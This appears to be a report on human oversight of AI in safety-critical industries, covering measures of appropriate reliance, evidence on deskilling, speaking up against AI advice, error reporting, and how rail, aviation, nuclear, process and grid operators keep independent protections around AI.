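Suppose two engineers each look at the same 100 photographs from finished jobs and decide whether the crack in each one needs repair. Each engineer is right about 74 photographs at first, and the AI is right about 84. Each engineer disagrees with the AI on 30 photographs, and the AI is right about 20 of those and the engineer about 10. Each engineer agrees with the AI on the other 70, including six where both the engineer and the AI are wrong.

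| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected by good advice | 15 of 20 (75%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Right first answers kept against bad advice | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 91 | 91 |
| Final answers that are correct | 83 | 91 |

Both engineers approve the AI's answer 91 times and override it nine times, so a manager who looked only at approval rates would think they were equally good. But five of engineer A's overrides reject correct advice, compared with one of engineer B's. Engineer A does slightly worse than the AI alone. Engineer B does better with the AI than either would alone, which is when Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate.

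Neither share shows the six cracks that both the engineer and the AI got wrong. These could be the most dangerous, and only evidence from another source, such as a later manual inspection, will reveal them.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on about 200 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants corrected 30% of their wrong first answers after good advice and kept 72% of their right ones after bad advice. There were only two possible answers, so they switched the other 28%. Participants therefore mostly kept their first answer, and changed it about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. This weakens the researchers' reading of the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI explained its advice, participants switched 39% of the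 time when it was right and 31% when it was wrong, a modest sign of better judgement.

A project needs to know both the share of their wrong answers that people correct and the share of their right answers that they keep. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples led people to correct more of their wrong answers than explanations that highlighted features of the case. But people who saw examples kept fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation. A supplier could make the examples look helpful or harmful by quoting only one of these results.

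A single overall score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 40% of cases without explanations and 38% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

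None of these figures can replace a site's own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. To produce its own figures, a contractor whose engineers already record an answer before seeing the AI's also needs the correct answers, which it can take from finished jobs where later work showed what was really there.

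On the invented bridge job, the engineer's results on 40 old photographs show a different problem from engineer A's. The engineer keeps nearly every right answer but rejects most of the good advice, usually because the software marks a crack without giving its width. The supplier adds the width, and the contractor repeats the test with different photographs. The contractor also repeats the reliance test and the seeded errors whenever the supplier changes the model, because a new model will make different mistakes that the engineer has not practised finding.

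## Keeping staff skilled and willing to object

Every check on the invented bridge job relies on somebody who can tell that an output is wrong and will say so. A graduate engineer who has never worked out a bending moment by hand can't object to a wrong one, however approachable the managers are. A crane driver with thirty years' experience may see at once that a lifting plan is wrong but keep quiet because the last person who held up a lift lost a bonus. The contractor has to give the graduate practice in hand calculation and protect the driver from being penalised for objecting.

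### How engineers learn to recognise mistakes

*What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?* (Rustell, 2026) gives the example of an engineer reviewing an AI-designed retaining wall. The calculations are correct, but she is uneasy about the ground in the site photographs because it reminds her of a site where an unrecorded trench had changed the drainage. She asks for more boreholes, and they reveal water that the first investigation missed.

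Rustell, who founded an AI firm, argues that engineers acquire this judgement from routine work. They check calculations, review drawings and write specifications beside an experienced colleague who explains the reasons. Contractors tend to give AI these tasks first. Suppose a graduate checks 300 calculations a year and 5% contain a mistake. The graduate then has 15 mistakes a year to learn from. If an AI does the calculations and gets 0.5% wrong, and the graduate checks only 60 a year, the graduate meets a mistake about once every three years.

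Bainbridge predicted a similar problem in process plants in 1983. The operators who supervised the first automatic controllers had learned the job by running the plant by hand, but their replacements would lack that experience.

### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known field evidence that experienced staff lose skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) is a retrospective study of the work of 19 doctors in four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the clinics installed AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

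The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from about three months before the installation and three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study's weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects published objections to the study. One is that neither the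 average number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Even with the AI switched on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the earlier 28.4%. Either the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, or changes in the patients and the workload explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the team took it away. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

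| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' rise while using the AI was statistically significant. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. By then they also had about 17 months' more experience, which could have hidden some deskilling.

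Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results make sense if people search less carefully while they use AI regularly and recover after they stop. Even a temporary decline would be a problem on a building site or in a control room when the software fails.

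Longer reliance may do more damage to skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### What is known about engineers

The nearest thing to a trial with infrastructure engineers is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), in which 52 software engineers completed two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer most needs. The assistant did not significantly reduce the time taken.

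A newer model than GPT-4o would probably not have helped the learners. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them, and learners using a better model would run into even fewer errors.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Way of using the assistant | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 86% | 24 |
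| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started alone and gradually handed over the work | 35% | 22 |
| Had it do the debugging, again and again | 24% | 31 |

The groups were small, from two people in the top row to seven who asked only about concepts. Participants also chose their own way of working, so stronger engineers may simply have asked better questions.

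*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) surveyed software engineers and found that most would not put an LLM's code into live use without human review, but about half often turned to an LLM before documentation or colleagues. Junior and mid-career staff did this more than senior staff. They may be properly wary of the output but still miss conversations in which a senior colleague would explain why something is wrong.

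The evidence on people who design buildings and infrastructure is mostly opinion. CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026) reports a survey by the Royal Institute of British Architects in which 61% of respondents agreed that AI will make it harder for early-career professionals to gain essential skills and experience.

HSE's planned work for 2026/27 includes ThinkSHARP, a project on "cognitive resilience" in safety decisions made with AI. HSE says the project will investigate how cognitive offloading affects human performance in major hazard and critical infrastructure industries.

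Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, and it is often harmless. Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes the researcher Gideon Nave, who contrasts it with "cognitive surrender", in which a person lets the AI make a decision and adopts it as their own without noticing. Someone who uses a calculator, by contrast, still does the reasoning. In experiments by Nave and a colleague, access to AI made people more confident even when the AI was wrong about half the time. An engineer's feeling of being in control is therefore poor evidence that they are still making the decisions themselves.

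Finding out whether people lose skill by offloading work to AI requires testing them without it at the start and again months later. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that nearly all large datasets on AI use lack such tests because they record only what people produce with the tool.

### Ways to protect skill

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The remedies below have some evidence behind them and seem worth trying.

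The Institution of Structural Engineers suggests that the most junior engineers should not use AI tools for traditional graduate work until they have shown that they understand the process themselves. The best support comes from a randomised trial with about a thousand school pupils, described by Fan. Pupils who practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than those who had no AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Pupils whose tutor gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had no AI. The trial supports withholding answers from learners, which is a narrower rule than withholding AI.

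Rustell proposes that graduates do manual checks before they see the AI's answer. Experiments in which people answered first mostly measured the quality of their decisions rather than what they learned, so the support for this proposal comes from the general finding that people remember things better when they have had to work them out.

Rustell also proposes having junior engineers explain why an AI output is correct, instead of just confirming that it is. This is consistent with the quiz results, where the software engineers who questioned the assistant until they understood its code did best, though there were very few of them. The explanation should be spoken to a person, because a graduate could ask an LLM to produce a written one.

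Regular practice without AI may not be enough to keep experienced staff skilled. In the Polish study, doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, but their detection rate still fell. They had no way of learning which adenomas they had missed. Practising on finished jobs is better, because engineers can compare their answers with what was later found in the ground.

What people practise also matters. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a controller who can still operate the signalling panel may have lost the habit of working out which trains will meet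 where.

Staff should also see their tools fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly than those who had only been told that the computer could be wrong, though still not thoroughly enough. The contractor should collect real errors from its own tools for this training, including problems the tools missed, because Skitka's students kept overlooking such problems after a verbal warning.

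### The case for early access

Keeping AI from juniors can mean that they miss more problems. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found growths in more of their patients while they had AI, so banning it for the sake of their training would have left some patients with undetected growths. An LLM may likewise find a hazard that a graduate would miss.

AI can also teach. In another trial that Fan describes, with 211 participants, people given an AI assistant scored higher on a later test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant write their text lost the benefit once they had to work without it. In a third trial, 968 people practised sympathetic conversation while an AI commented on their attempts, and they improved a great deal.

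A ban also has practical problems. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) notes that software employers increasingly expect new recruits to arrive able to use AI. Graduates barred from using the firm's tool may use one on their phone, where nobody can see what they asked. And an engineer who first uses the tool on the day they gain authority to approve its work has had no chance to learn how it behaves.

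A general ban may well do more harm than good, but a limit on particular tasks seems well worth the drawbacks.

From the first day, the graduate on the invented bridge job may ask the LLM about concepts and have it comment on finished work. The LLM may not produce a lifting calculation for the graduate until the graduate has done five correctly by hand and explained them to the safety engineer. The graduate's lists are never the only ones, so the crew still benefits from the LLM's search.

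### Why people who see a problem keep quiet

Skill is of little use if staff do not speak up. Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, led the review of building regulations after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. In a lecture on 23 September 2026, reported in IMechE's *‘There are no new accidents, just different people making the same mistakes’*, Hackitt said that perhaps the biggest shock was how many people in the system had known before the fire that the system was broken and that others were cutting corners. They saw their own tasks in isolation and felt no connection to the purpose of providing safe buildings.

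Hackitt also criticised the "rampant" deployment of AI, but the account of Grenfell is more useful to a project team. It shows that many people can know about a danger without anything changing. A better way to object might not have prevented the fire, since those who knew may have had nobody to tell who was willing to act.

The nuclear industry tries to prevent this by expecting a questioning attitude from everyone. Staff look for signs that something differs from what they expected, and stop to find out why. *Safety Culture* (1991), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, describes the idea as a set of questions that workers ask themselves before a task, such as whether they understand it, what could go wrong and what they would do then. A controller using AI advice might add, "What would I see on this screen if the advice were wrong?"

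The evidence for it is indirect. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed 2,876 workers at nearly all American nuclear power stations and found that stations with a better safety culture tended to do better on some measures of performance. But running a station well may just as easily lead to a good safety culture as result from one.

Aviation has a longer history of training people to speak up and has studied the results more closely. In 1977 a KLM captain began to take off in fog at Tenerife while a Pan Am jet was still on the runway. The flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain said it was, and nobody raised it again. The collision killed 583 people. Airlines responded to this and similar accidents with crew resource management, which teaches crews to use everyone's knowledge. Junior members learn to state a concern, repeat it more firmly and propose an action,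 while captains learn to ask for objections and take them well.

*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 studies of crew training. The training generally changed how crews behaved, mostly as observed in simulators, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had reduced accidents. A single course may do very little. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took it beforehand challenged their colleagues no more than the others did. The anaesthetists said that one obstacle was uncertainty about whether there was a problem, so practice at recognising errors probably also helps people to object.

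On building sites, the equivalent is stop-work authority. Anyone, including a subcontractor on their first day, may halt a job they believe is dangerous without asking permission, and a named person must resolve the concern before work restarts. British law partly backs this by protecting workers from punishment for leaving a place where they reasonably believe there is serious and imminent danger. There is much less evidence on whether these policies change behaviour, because it is nearly impossible to count the times somebody should have stopped work and didn't.

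### How deadlines, targets and blame undo the training

The KLM crew at Tenerife were close to their legal limit on working hours, and a further delay could have stranded them and their passengers. Similar pressure affects AI users too. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports on senior software engineering students who handed more and more decisions to AI during a team project. The researchers identify three conditions that pushed the students to do this, all of which junior developers also face at work: unfamiliar technology, delivery pressure outside their control and an expectation that they would use AI. The researchers interpreted the students' own accounts, so they can't determine how much each condition contributed.

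Colleagues also come to expect the speed that AI allows. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* cites research in a software company where this happened after AI made individual tasks faster. An engineer who spends two days on a hazard list would then look slow, though the same work would have seemed careful a year earlier. The Institution of Structural Engineers adds that smaller design teams give each person more work and fewer colleagues to turn to.

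Targets can unintentionally discourage staff from objecting. If a contractor measures the LLM's success by "drafts accepted without changes", every correction makes the figures worse. Measuring hours saved similarly counts against anyone who takes the time to phone the gas company.

Blame for overriding the software is harder to remove because managers can see the delays that overrides cause more easily than the accidents they prevent. Suppose a controller on the invented railway stops trains against the software's advice 20 times in a year, and 19 of the stops turn out to be unnecessary. Each of the 19 produces a delay report with the controller's name on it. The other stop prevents an accident, but because no accident happens, it may look like another unnecessary delay. A controller who follows wrong advice can say that the computer recommended it, so agreeing with the software is the safest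 course for the controller's career.

The railway therefore judges an override by what the controller knew at the time, and records the delay against the project. Managers may still ask about a pattern of overrides, because a controller who overrides everything may lack skill or be working with a broken sensor. They also review some of the decisions where the controller agreed with the software, because people learn to agree if they are questioned only when they disagree.

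### Reporting AI errors

An objection on one site may protect people on another if somebody writes it down. Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS) collects concerns about structural and fire safety from anyone who works on a structure, at any stage of its life. ICE's *Help CROSS to create a safer built environment* explains that the service is confidential and publishes what it learns without names. Two engineering institutions founded the British service in 1976, and CROSS now also operates in the United States and Australasia. In 2025 the Building Safety Regulator appointed CROSS to run the official voluntary reporting system until at least 2028.

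Confidential reporting is useful mainly because it reveals patterns across firms. A contractor that finds an LLM misreading a crane table may blame a bad scan, but five such reports from different firms suggest a fault in the tool. Confidential reporting is too slow for an immediate danger, so the worker stops the job first and reports afterwards. It also does not replace the accident reports that the law requires.

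For that, the report has to contain more than "AI gave wrong answer, engineer corrected it". The invented contractor uses this form.

| What the report records | Example |
|---|---|
| Task, tool and model version | Lifting plan for beam 6, drafted by the LLM, with the version from the log |
| What the tool had to work from | Crane manual, site drawing and beam schedule, all attached |
| What was wrong or missing | It used the crane's capacity with its supports fully extended, but the compound has room for half |
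| The correct answer and its source | 5 tonnes, from the manual, and not 9. The beam weighs 7 tonnes |
| Who noticed, and how | The crane driver, who thought the figure looked high |
| Who had not noticed, and their conditions | The safety engineer, reviewing six plans in an afternoon |
| How far the error got | The plan reached the crew, and nobody lifted anything |
| Where else it could be | Every plan since the compound changed shape |

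The row about the crane driver is easy to leave out, but it may be the most valuable. It shows that the last safeguard was one person's experience, after the earlier review had failed. The row about the safety engineer includes the workload so that the manager can change it. Staff also use this form when they reject good advice, so that the records don't contain only one kind of mistake.

The contractor publishes what it changed after each report, normally within a week, because few people will file a second report if they never hear what happened to the first. It does not set a target of fewer reports, since people could meet it by not reporting.

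### A schedule for the bridge project

The fictional contractor and railway put the training and the reporting into one schedule and set aside time for both in the programme. Together they take each engineer about two hours a week.

| When | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before a tool goes live | Engineers, crew leaders, controllers and their managers | They work through ten real failures of the tool, then practise objecting, with the managers on the receiving end |
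| First two months | Graduate engineer | Hand calculations first, then a spoken explanation to the safety engineer, who releases the LLM one task at a time |
| Every week | Engineers | One hazard list or calculation from a finished job, without AI, compared with what the job later revealed |
| Every shift | Controllers and crews | The briefing includes the latest AI error and a reminder of who can stop the work, which is everyone |
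| Every month | Controllers | A simulated closure with the adviser switched off, and another in which some of its advice is wrong |
| Every month | Project manager | Reviews the reports, overrides and delays, and tells staff what will change |
| After a change of model | Everyone who uses the tool | New failure examples and another seeded-error test |
| Every three months | Somebody from outside the project | Asks staff in private whether they would stop a job, and what happened to the last person who did |
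| At any time | Anyone | Stop the job, tell the person in charge, and report by the end of the shift. Structural concerns that could affect other projects also go to CROSS |

In the third week of night work, the graduate stops a lift because the beam number on the plan differs from the one painted on the steel. The plan turns out to be right. The check takes 25 minutes, so the crew has to leave the last beam for the following night. At the next briefing, the project manager thanks the graduate in front of the crew, charges the delay to the project and asks the steel supplier to repaint the beams.

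## How rail, aviation, nuclear and process-plant operators limit reliance on AI

In the invented bridge example, the beam could wait after the graduate stopped the lift. An aircraft in flight or a reactor with a fault often can't wait while someone investigates a concern, so the rail, aviation, nuclear and process industries have built protections that work even if nobody objects in time. Most of these protections are older than AI, and the industries' regulators are now working out where AI fits.

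Four questions make the industries comparable:

1. What may the AI advise on or do?
2. What independent protection remains if the AI is wrong?
3. What must the operator be able to do?
4. What evidence does the regulator want before anyone uses it?

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A 1995 shipping accident illustrates why the second question matters, although it involved ordinary automation and no AI. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. In its 1997 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the cable to the receiver's antenna had separated within about an hour of departure. The receiver gave a brief alarm, showed a small "DR" on its display, and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading without accounting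 for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by the estimates.

For about 34 hours the officers plotted the ship's position every hour. They took each position from the same receiver that fed the autopilot, so their checks always agreed with it. The ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles from Nantucket Island and 17 miles from where they believed it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

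If the 17-mile error built up evenly over 34 hours, it grew by half a mile an hour, too slowly for any one plot to look odd beside the last. The bridge also had Loran-C, which used radio signals from land and was giving correct positions. At that rate, comparing the Loran-C and GPS positions after ten hours would have shown a gap of about five miles. The officers did not compare them because they kept Loran-C as a backup for when the GPS failed, and did not know that the GPS had failed.

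They also missed the other clues. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lane, and mistook it for that buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that the ship had passed it. The depth sounder did not rely on satellites, but its alarm was set to zero metres, so it could not warn them of shallow water.

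The Board listed the officers' over-reliance on automation first in its finding of probable cause. It also blamed the company's training, the design of the bridge system, the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. The officers had hours to act and could have taken over the steering at any moment, but no person or machine routinely compared the position in use with one that did not come from the GPS.

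### Railways

AI already helps staff on Britain's railway find faults early and respond to disruption, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *Britain's Rail Industry Unites Behind First Joint AI Action Plan*. It could soon do more of the dispatching. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of European rail, grid and air traffic operators, describes two designs that railways are exploring. In one, software detects a disruption, chooses a new plan and carries it out, while supervisors adjust settings such as how long a delay must be before the software reacts. In the other, the dispatcher and the software check each other's proposals.

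A railway can consider the first design because other equipment prevents collisions. The rail regulator ORR's *SRC Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) calls signalling fundamental to safety because it keeps trains apart and avoids conflicting moves. The central part of signalling, the interlocking, prevents any person or software from setting conflicting routes, so a bad dispatching plan should cause delays rather than a crash.

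Track workers have much less protection. An interlocking does not detect a crew, so the crew depends on staff blocking the line correctly and on phone calls between the right people. Hines (2026), in *Chief Inspector’s review*, calls track worker safety a key concern and cites a fatal incident at Radlett as evidence that staff do not always put planned protections in place. Because of this difference, the invented railway lets its software change the timetable fairly freely but restricts its role in reopening the line.

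The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), Britain's rail safety body, has tried to define what railway staff need from AI. In *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, Leach, McCulloch and Arnes (2025) reviewed 187 papers, focusing on cars, healthcare and aviation. They then tested draft principles in interviews with experts on AI, rail and human factors, and settled on seven.

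- User empowerment: divide the tasks so that the AI makes up for human limits and the workload stays manageable.
- Ongoing capability development: keep staff competent as the AI changes, so that they do not become passive.
- Collaborative human-AI teamwork: plan how people and the AI will coordinate.
- Transparency and explainability: give users enough information to question the AI and step in.
- Calibrated trust: help users to rely on the AI as much as it deserves.
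- Ethical awareness: look for bias in the training data and the decisions.
- Proactive organisational readiness: prepare the organisation as well as the users.

These principles are sensible, but they are hard to fail. A supplier could claim "calibrated trust" without measuring it. None of the seven covers what protects a person if the AI is wrong, because they are human factors principles and that protection is handled in signalling and risk assessment. A team that used them alone could satisfy all seven and still have no barrier against an AI error. The teamwork principle may even undermine the one on trust, because staff who think of software as a teammate may give it the same benefit of the doubt they give a colleague.

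Leach and colleagues call the principles an initial contribution and leave applying them to real railway cases for later work. Leach's *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors into the design and operation* illustrates them with a scenario in which platform cameras keep flagging people in hoodies as likely trespassers. A safety officer notices and reports the pattern, and an investigation finds that the AI had learned to associate hoodies with trespass. Because the scenario is invented, it can't test the principles, but it shows how a person who judges each alert separately would miss errors that appear only across many alerts.

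RSSB has also produced a toolkit for assessing changes that involve AI, described on its project page, *Enabling the effective introduction of AI solutions into rail*. The toolkit contains open-ended questions to help a team define the change, a second set to help assess it, and pointers to guidance. The second set follows the Common Safety Method, which the British rail network must use to assess changes. The first version was a proof of concept, and RSSB was still refining it and filling in the guidance.

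The rail regulator ORR's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) states that operators must manage digital risks, including those from AI, within their safety management systems, like any other risk. ORR does not plan separate rules for AI. Four of the plan's six actions concern operators' safety evidence.

| Action | Due |
|---|---|
| Publish a Digital Safety Strategy, with a chapter on the main risks | End of September 2026 |
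| Update guidance on how rail safety law applies to digital technology and AI | End of December 2026 |
| Report on how AI is used in authorising trains and infrastructure | End of March 2027 |
| Report on sandboxes and other new ways to regulate | End of March 2027 |

The other two concern passenger data and public datasets. ORR will report progress in its normal annual cycle. The deadlines mostly concern documents, so meeting them would not show that operators manage AI any better. A review of the rail safety regulations also found that few people in the industry knew about the existing standards and guidance, which suggests that publishing more may not be enough.

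ORR will look at using AI at three stages of train authorisation: when applicants produce evidence that a train meets the standards, when assessment bodies evaluate that evidence, and when ORR assesses the application. If the tools at all three stages were built on the same model, they could all miss the same fault. ORR has so far promised only to explore these uses, so it still has time to require different tools or a manual check at one of the stages.

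Hines complains that assurance too often shows that arrangements exist on paper, with little evidence that they work in practice. The review does not discuss AI, but the complaint would also apply to an operator whose only evidence of human oversight was a written procedure for the controller to review the AI's advice.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI by how it shares work with its user. The examples below are invented.

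| Level | What the AI does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Software sorts old flight data into categories |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | A display suggests an airport to a pilot |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically, under human oversight | Software reroutes an aircraft while a controller watches |
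| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A drone inspects a runway with nobody watching |

EASA's levels describe how work is divided between people and the AI, and a higher level is not necessarily more dangerous. A Level 1 tool can cause a crash if the pilot follows its bad advice, while a Level 3 drone over an empty field may endanger nobody. EASA therefore wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the system.

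Under its rule for tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If staff rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk.

Operators can easily overestimate how much of an AI tool's output they have verified. Lufthansa Group has been investigating an LLM that helps with troubleshooting, according to EASA. Suppose such a tool identifies a faulty pump, and a mechanic tests the pump before replacing it. The mechanic has verified that fault. But if the mechanic also concludes that nothing else is wrong because the tool reported no other faults, nobody has verified that conclusion, and under EASA's rule the tool would need to be qualified for it.

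Airliners also have protection that does not depend on an AI adviser or the controller, including equipment that warns pilots about the ground and other aircraft. EASA states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It expects people to have a workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. It suggests that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. This question could rule out some designs, such as one in which a controller has to watch 40 automatic decisions an hour and spot the wrong one.

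EASA asks applicants to state first what the system is for and what it should not be used for. They then have to show how they chose and labelled the data, how the system performs in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how they will detect any decline in its performance once it is in service.

Much of this is still a proposal. In November 2025 EASA published draft standards for AI that assists people or works with them (broadly, Levels 1 and 2). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. For Level 3, EASA (2026) released draft guidance in June and took comments until 12 August. Thinking on this is more detailed in aviation than in rail, but airlines don't yet have a finished set of AI rules. Existing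 approval rules still apply, and EASA insists that AI cannot lower their requirements.

### Nuclear power

The British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It advises developers to consider how serious the consequences of an AI failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. A tool that searches maintenance records for an engineer would need far less evidence than one that adjusts a cooling system by itself. The paper also advises developers to start from established nuclear engineering principles and to design the surrounding system to tolerate AI failures.

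That last piece of advice makes sense because testing alone cannot rule out very rare failures. Suppose a regulator wanted to be 95% confident that an AI would fail to shut down a reactor no more than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule used for dip samples, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Each test would have to resemble a real emergency, and a new version of the model would restart the count. It is much easier to keep a conventional shutdown system and let the AI advise on something else.

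Nuclear designers also assume that operators will respond slowly. A long-standing rule of thumb in Britain is that no safety function should depend on an operator acting within 30 minutes of a fault. Automatic systems start the protection, giving operators time to work out what has happened. Under the safety assessment principles of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), operators should be able to start a safety system but not cancel one that is acting correctly.

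A British operator must make a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the plant is safe, and any AI that affects safety would have to appear in it. HSE has worked with ONR and the Environment Agency on regulatory sandboxing for AI in nuclear installations. A sandbox lets regulators and developers work through a proposed use before anyone depends on it. This can reveal missing evidence while the design is easy to change, but the operator still needs the safety case afterwards.

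### Process plants

Long before anyone proposed putting AI in a control room, chemical plants and refineries used one system to run the plant and a separate one to stop it when something went wrong. The international standard IEC 61511 covers the shutdown system, called a safety instrumented system, which normally has its own sensor, logic and valve.

Suppose an AI decides how fast to fill a fuel tank and aims to keep it 80% full. A separate safety system uses a switch to close the inlet valve at 90%, whatever the AI decides. If the AI or the ordinary controls would overfill the tank once every ten years, and the safety system fails one in every 100 times it is needed, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years.

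If both systems use the same level gauge, and a stuck gauge causes one in ten of the overfills, the safety system also reads the wrong level in those cases and does nothing. That cause alone produces an overflow about every 100 years. With the other causes added, there is an overflow about every 92 years, nearly 11 times as often as before, even though the plant still has two systems.

AI can also weaken this protection without altering the safety system. An AI that raises output by keeping the tank at 88% may trigger the switch once a year instead of once every ten years. The switch is as reliable as before, but it has ten times as many chances to fail, so the tank would overflow ten times as often, about once a century. Operators should therefore count how often the safety system acts before and after they introduce an AI. They should also be wary of letting the AI recommend when to bypass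 the safety system or postpone its tests.

Separate equipment still needs testing. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank's gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling the tank. Investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous few months. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. The tank overflowed, and the explosion injured 43 people.

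IEC 61508, the general safety-system standard behind IEC 61511, lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at the three higher of its four safety levels. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites a newer technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which discusses putting non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. Both documents are broadly consistent with letting AI run a process while keeping conventional equipment to shut it down.

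In Britain, operators of the most hazardous sites must submit a safety report showing that they have the measures needed to prevent major accidents. How they should cover AI in that report is less settled. HSE has studied how AI interacts with process safety at major-hazard sites in a project called Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute. HSE's statement on AI lists the project but gives no findings.

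### Electricity grids

Mussi and colleagues describe an AI assistant that would recommend ways to relieve overloaded power lines, such as rerouting power, changing which generators run, using batteries or limiting consumption. Engineers now find these remedies largely by experience and then test them in a simulator.

Each possible action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. Suppose an overheating power line will disconnect automatically in 20 minutes, and changing the output of two power stations takes 12. The engineer has to decide within eight minutes. If testing the plan in the simulator takes five minutes, the AI's recommendation has to arrive within three. Even an excellent recommendation that arrives after six minutes is too late to test, so the engineer can only accept it on trust or reject it.

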